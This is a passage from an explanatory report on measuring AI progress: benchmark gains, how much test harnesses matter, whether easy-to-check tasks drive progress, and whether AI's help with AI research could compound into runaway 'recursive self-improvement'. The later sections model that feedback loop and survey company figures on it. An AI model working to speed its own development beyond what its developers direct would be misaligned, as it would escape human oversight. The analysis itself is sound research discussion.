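A single score also doesn't show what a model is unusually good or bad at. Epoch AI looked for a second factor in the scores and found a small one, of borderline statistical significance. It was positive for tasks that involve operating software and negative for vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI's researcher named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values, while several OpenAI models had the lowest. Anthropic has concentrated on programming agents, and at the time its models weren't as exceptional at advanced mathematics.

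### From near zero to near perfect

Scores on difficult benchmarks can rise fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article in the Chinese publication QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra.

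The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems instead of 50, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would equal about 9% on the rest.

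ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a solution. The score depends on whether the player solves the game and how few actions it takes. People can solve every game, but the best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

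A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the game to the model, returns the model's moves to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Both harnesses ran the same model at several levels of reasoning effort:

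| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter let it keep what it had already worked out about a game, so it had less to reconstruct on each turn. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the extra 34 points came from the surrounding software.

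OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, improved similarly to Astra after the company retained the model's reasoning and let it condense conversations.

Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison, including in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, while the Provider Adapter score better shows what a customer could achieve with the features OpenAI offers.

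ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games. On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is good evidence that Astra can work out new games of this kind efficiently. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike many real situations, so ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

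Success at unfamiliar games also doesn't show that a model improves with practice. For EBR-bench, researchers had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. Astra came out later, so this result doesn't settle how well it would do.

### Paid work and open-ended research

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's work.

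When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%).

Better models probably account for only part of this gain. The newer agents also had stronger supporting software, including a second agent that criticised the work and asked for revisions. The budget was $50 per project for most models, but $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar supporting software, so the model probably mattered a lot.

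A low score on paid work isn't enough to show that progress is uneven. The Remote Labor Index may simply be harder than other tests of the same general capability. Its results follow Epoch AI's index closely:

| Model | Capabilities Index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
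| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

Only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are out of order, and the difference between them is just five projects.

There is clearer evidence that the agents are uneven in which projects they complete. The evaluation organisation METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour. This measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

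AI agents often do worse on programming tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that this wasn't true of freelance work. The agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. They could do some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which can be quick for a professional. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be used to predict which freelance jobs a model can do.

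Even perfect scores on such tests wouldn't mean that AI could replace the people who do the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A freelance brief comes with its files and instructions, whereas employees often have to find out what needs doing and whom to ask.

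Progress looks more even on ordinary text-based tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI improves abruptly at a few tasks at a time or gradually at many. They used more than 6,000 tasks based on the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. The study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it excludes much of the work that is hardest for agents.

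Open-ended research is harder still to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they show that agents can carry out experiments without producing research that experts accept.

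These benchmarks cover only work done on a computer, so they don't measure how fast AI is improving at physical tasks. One reason to expect slower progress on those tasks is that robots may have to learn in an imperfect simulator, as the robot footballers described earlier did.

### Does progress depend on cheap checks?

The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy have both argued that AI advances fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. This follows from how feedback loops work, since a fast, accurate verifier can score millions of attempts. But almost any result could seem to fit the idea if people decided afterwards which tasks were easy to check.

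A fair test would rank tasks by how much effort they take to check and how reliable the checks are, before anyone looked at the results. It would then compare tasks on which models start at about the same level and for which developers have similar amounts of training data. If the explanation is right, scores should rise faster on the tasks that take less effort to check.

The three benchmarks above allow only a rough comparison. Percentages are misleading here because a score near 100% can't rise much further. The table instead uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% has odds of 1, and a score of 80% has odds of 4.

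| Test | How success is judged | Period | Best score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Rules of the game | March to September 2026 | 0.5% → 62.7% | about 330 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Known answer | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% → 98% | about 900 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | About eight months | 2.5% → 15.8% | about 7 |

Scores rose far more on the two tests with automatic checks, as the explanation predicts, but the tasks on those tests are also much more alike. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard, a model that learns to solve one will soon solve most of them, and its score will rise sharply. The Remote Labor Index covers everything from architecture to audio, so scores on it would probably rise more gradually even if every project had a perfect automatic check. There is also a selection effect, because researchers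 build most benchmarks around tasks they can mark easily.

Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim. Checking an ARC-AGI-3 solution was just as easy in March 2026, when the best models scored almost nothing, as it was in September. AlphaProof did much worse at combinatorics than at algebra, although Lean checks both equally well. Performance on freelance work improved sixfold without an easy, reliable check. Mertens and colleagues found broad gains, including on many tasks that no simple program could mark. Yin and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat with a learned reward model raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer check.

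Answers that are easy to check therefore seem to be an advantage, but neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid progress. Models need to be able to solve some of the problems already, and developers have to want the skill enough to pay for the training.

If checks do matter, developers can speed up progress in other areas by finding ways to check more kinds of answers. A simple rule can compare a number with the correct one, but it may reject a correct explanation that is worded unexpectedly. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that rule-based checks worked for surprisingly few questions. Training with these checks could produce worse results as the researchers added more free-form answers from different subjects.

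A language model replaced the rules, grading each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The reward can be a probability instead of a pass or fail, so an answer that is probably correct might earn 0.8. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a judge of the same size outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. The larger model is a general-purpose model, so some of the lead may come from training on this kind of question rather than from the new judge.

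The method still needs a reference answer, so it extends automatic checking to free-form answers only when the correct answer is already known. It doesn't solve the problem for work that can succeed in many different ways, such as advertising, where two excellent advertisements for the same company may have almost nothing in common.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether a model could judge this kind of work. It built an automatic judge that opened both the agent's files and the professional's, and adjusted it to match the average human verdict on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted every project that people did, people would have rejected about 65% of the projects it approved, so developers who used its approvals as training data would mostly be rewarding work that people had rejected.

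One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such mistakes can happen. It used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires some of the same software skills that the agents lack. The automatic judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress even though it would make a poor verifier for training.

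### Broad improvement without transfer

If a company trains a model on mathematics, programming and law, and its score rises by 10 points in each, the published scores don't show whether training in one domain helped in the others. Each kind of training could have added 10 points in its own domain and nothing elsewhere, or 4 points in its own domain and 3 in each of the others.

Training on mathematics alone would distinguish the two cases. If the gains were separate, the mathematics score would rise by 10 points and the other two wouldn't change. If the gains transferred, mathematics would rise by 4 points and the others by 3 each. The controlled studies in the previous section ran experiments of this kind, but on much smaller models. Outsiders can't do the same for the leading commercial models, because companies train on many domains at once and don't publish enough about their data.

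Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In a contingent world, each ability needs its own work, and models improve broadly because customers want many abilities and developers invest in all of them. Both worlds would produce a strong common factor across benchmarks.

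The small "Claudiness" factor is weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on programming agents didn't make its models equally strong elsewhere. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries. If training on programming were enough to make a model good at accounting, developers would have less reason to buy accounting tasks. This isn't conclusive, since they might buy the tasks to speed up progress that would eventually come from transfer anyway.

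Tests on unfamiliar tasks should help, and Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is some of the best evidence for the deep view. The games in its main test set aren't public, so Astra probably hadn't seen them. But the format was public, and OpenAI could have trained the model on many similar games. Without the training records, nobody outside the company can tell how unfamiliar the games were to Astra.

It may not matter which view is right to someone who only wants to use a model. It matters more for predicting future progress, because if broad progress is contingent, it will continue only while developers can afford to pay for it.

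## Can a system's gains speed up its own development?

The feedback loops in games, mathematics and chat products make a system better at its task, while people still decide how to build it. AlphaGo Zero's self-play improved its Go, but did not change the search algorithm, network design or training code that DeepMind's engineers had developed. A feedback loop could also improve that engineering. If a model writes better training code, its developers can use the code to build the next model, which may write even better training code.

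*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) says a system has "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that can make further progress more easily. The successor may need less effort for a gain of the same size, or get a bigger gain from the same resources. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue across a whole sequence of systems. According to a note published by METR (2026), some writers use that term for any feedback, and others only for AI development that needs no people.

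There is little academic evidence on whether a system's gains can speed up its own development. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside check, such as a suite of tests. The best evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from the companies that build the systems, and outsiders can't verify most of it.

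### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had long argued about "foom", a sudden, runaway growth in one AI system's abilities. Yudkowsky's case had rested mostly on what happens when a system improves itself. AlphaGo Zero did not do this. In his MIRI post, Yudkowsky argued that this made its progress more significant, because people had produced gains that looked like foom just by improving and simplifying a design.

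AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries, and its simple design came from one laboratory. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence against Hanson, whom he understood to expect progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, in which case no single laboratory should pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky argued that if a program that lacks people's general intelligence can improve like this, we shouldn't expect a more general system to improve slowly, one field at a time.

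Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system whose rules fully specify the game, so a program can learn it without observing the outside world. But people had the same rules and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Hanson's side could still argue that the wider world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn. Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

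Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Software already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Programmers solve most problems by combining many such tools, and managing the combination becomes the hard part. He argued that the best evidence of how complex a broad system must be is the complexity of existing ones, such as the human brain, and that one capable program built mainly around one simple tool provides little evidence.

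Later developments support Yudkowsky's view of how far simple methods reach. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for chess and shogi as well as Go, and a single language model can now work on mathematics, programming and legal questions. Hanson had estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, but progress has since been much faster.

Hanson's position looks stronger on the role of accumulated knowledge. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers still buy training tasks for one industry after another. No laboratory has pulled far ahead, either. An Anthropic model had the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in June 2026, and an OpenAI model had it in September.

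Yudkowsky's concession has mattered more than he expected. Outside closed systems like Go, developers have to find or build a verifier, and loops that rely on a model's own judgement often stop improving the model within a few rounds. Whether AI can speed up AI research depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. None of this evidence settles that question, because people did the research on AlphaGo Zero.

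### When feedback compounds

Suppose an AI system improves its developers' training methods enough to add one unit of capability to the next model. That model finds improvements worth another g units, the one after it adds g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − g) units. Feedback therefore adds about 1% to the original gain if g = 0.01 and doubles it if g = 0.5. At g = 1, every round adds as much as the first, so the total has no limit. At g = 1.1, each round adds 10% more than the last, and the first ten add up to about 16 units.

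This sum treats each improvement as if it helped only the next round. But a faster training program doesn't wear out, and it can speed up every later project. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a model that allows for this. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. In the simplest case, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, A improves at the rate

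dA/dt = kA^E

where k is a constant and E is the strength of all the feedback together. A 1% rise in A makes the rate of discovery E% higher.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^(E−1). If E = 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. Algorithms keep improving, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. If E = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If E = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, and A would become infinite in a finite time under this formula, though some limit would stop the growth before then. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with E above 1 a "self-sustaining acceleration" because it needs no extra people or computing power.

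In this model, weak feedback therefore slows growth, whereas in the simple sum it caps the total. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grow steadily, the formula 1/(1 − g) still gives the factor by which AI's contribution to research speeds up progress in the long run. Here g is the further capability that each unit of capability eventually brings through that contribution. Progress is 1% faster for g = 0.01 and twice as fast for g = 0.5. The two measures of feedback, g and E, reach 1 at the same point.

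### AI's part in AI research

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, slightly shortened the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. It uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, and keeps the versions that do best on an automatic test. It sped up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) used in Gemini's training, which cut training time by about 1%.

That saving lets the same machines do about 1.01 times as much training. If all of Google's AI research sped up in proportion, a period of work that would have saved 1% would now save 1.01%, so the feedback adds a hundredth of the original gain in each such period. Kernel gains are also limited. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve shows that the loop exists, but this result gives no reason to think it is strong.

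Companies report much larger effects from programming agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

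In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how their output with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates are easy to get wrong because people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is a real advance on a task with a clear goal and an automatic check, but the original program had plenty of easy improvements left, since a person could make it four times faster within a working day.

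Another test used code whose easy improvements had already been found. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated, very uncertainly, that each 1% speedup had taken people about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, so the same budget would have bought about a 4% speedup from human experts.

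*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low-hanging fruit, so its early results can be a poor guide to how much more it will find.

### What share of the work does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

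Claude models did much of the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The rise from under 1% is too large for a small rating error to explain, but nobody outside the company has checked the ratings.

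The index also doesn't measure speed. If its 26% were a share of working time and AI did that share instantly, people would still need 74% of the original time, so the whole job would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

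OpenAI's figures also measure activity. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours in total than people. The company also claims to have built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

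An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, so the ratio of 3.1 doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going four times as fast. Researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but the company's computing power had also grown. Over six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

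### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI's help with research is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability in points on Epoch AI's index and multiplied three quantities:

g = (return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress)

The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means 1% more effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. The last is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 index points, and gaining one point takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that is one point better makes its developers' research 15% more productive, that is enough to gain the next point, and g = 1.

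The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since quadrupled their output, each point raised output by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that feedback is too weak to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

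Their conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The first row below uses their values, and each of the others changes one of them:

| Assumption | Extra research effort per index point | g |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI has quadrupled research output | 9% | 0.6 |
| AI has only doubled it | 4% | 0.3 |
| AI has quadrupled staff output, but staff provide a third of research effort | 3% | 0.2 |
| AI has quadrupled research output, and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 1.2 |

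The second row uses a factor of 2, the top of the 1.4 to 2 range that technical workers gave in a METR survey. The third row uses an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The third row is probably more realistic than the first, because faster programmers don't create more computing power.

The last row crosses the threshold. It uses a 2026 estimate of progress across the whole training process, whereas the threefold figure covers only a model's initial training. But the calculation still assumes that research effort triples each year. Effort may recently have grown faster, which would mean that each unit of it achieved less and that g is lower. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing power used by programming agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

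The evidence favors a g below 1 but doesn't rule out a value above 1. In the METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, points to the same conclusion. In the model, a lasting doubling of the pace requires g = 0.5. The finding fits the second and third rows better than the first, although feedback that strengthened only this year might not have had its full effect yet.

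### Experiments, computing power and judgement

The value of g could also fall as AI improves, if research comes to depend on something that AI can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while experiments and other development work took the rest. If agents suggest ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will wait to be tested. Nobody yet knows to what extent better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, and one study of the question was inconclusive.

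An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers could use more computing power than they have. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of processors devoted to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Some better algorithms may help only developers who can train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

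C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Doubling A alone leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling both raises it to 400. Real algorithms are unlikely to be this restrictive, but there is evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones.

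Research also needs someone to choose the questions and judge the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals, and OpenAI finds that high-level planning makes up a tiny share of its agents' output. Chen and colleagues treat choosing and judging as separate problems. Better verifiers could make it easier to judge whether a result is correct, but they don't help with the earlier step of deciding what deserves to be checked.

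In one of Anthropic's experiments, people had already made that decision. Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their experiments themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. When agents tackled more open-ended questions from two unpublished papers, the papers' authors rejected both results.

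Claude's judgement may be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so these figures aren't evidence that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase from one model to the next is more informative, although the judge was also a Claude model.

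Anthropic argues that weak judgement wouldn't prevent faster progress, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect it to sustain itself, because scaling up needs more computing power than any other part of the work.

### Faster research on a narrow front

The loop can speed up even if AI improves only at the skills that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which contribute to better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. Progress could speed up in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while continuing at its old pace elsewhere.

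Even the narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total to 50.5, and no further speedup can bring it below 50. Progress would then stall unless AI could also improve the other process.

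Gains could still spread if the research produced a better general method. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers, while optimizing its benchmark scores, an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. Developers could then apply the algorithm in fields where data is scarce, even if the system that found it performed poorly in those fields.
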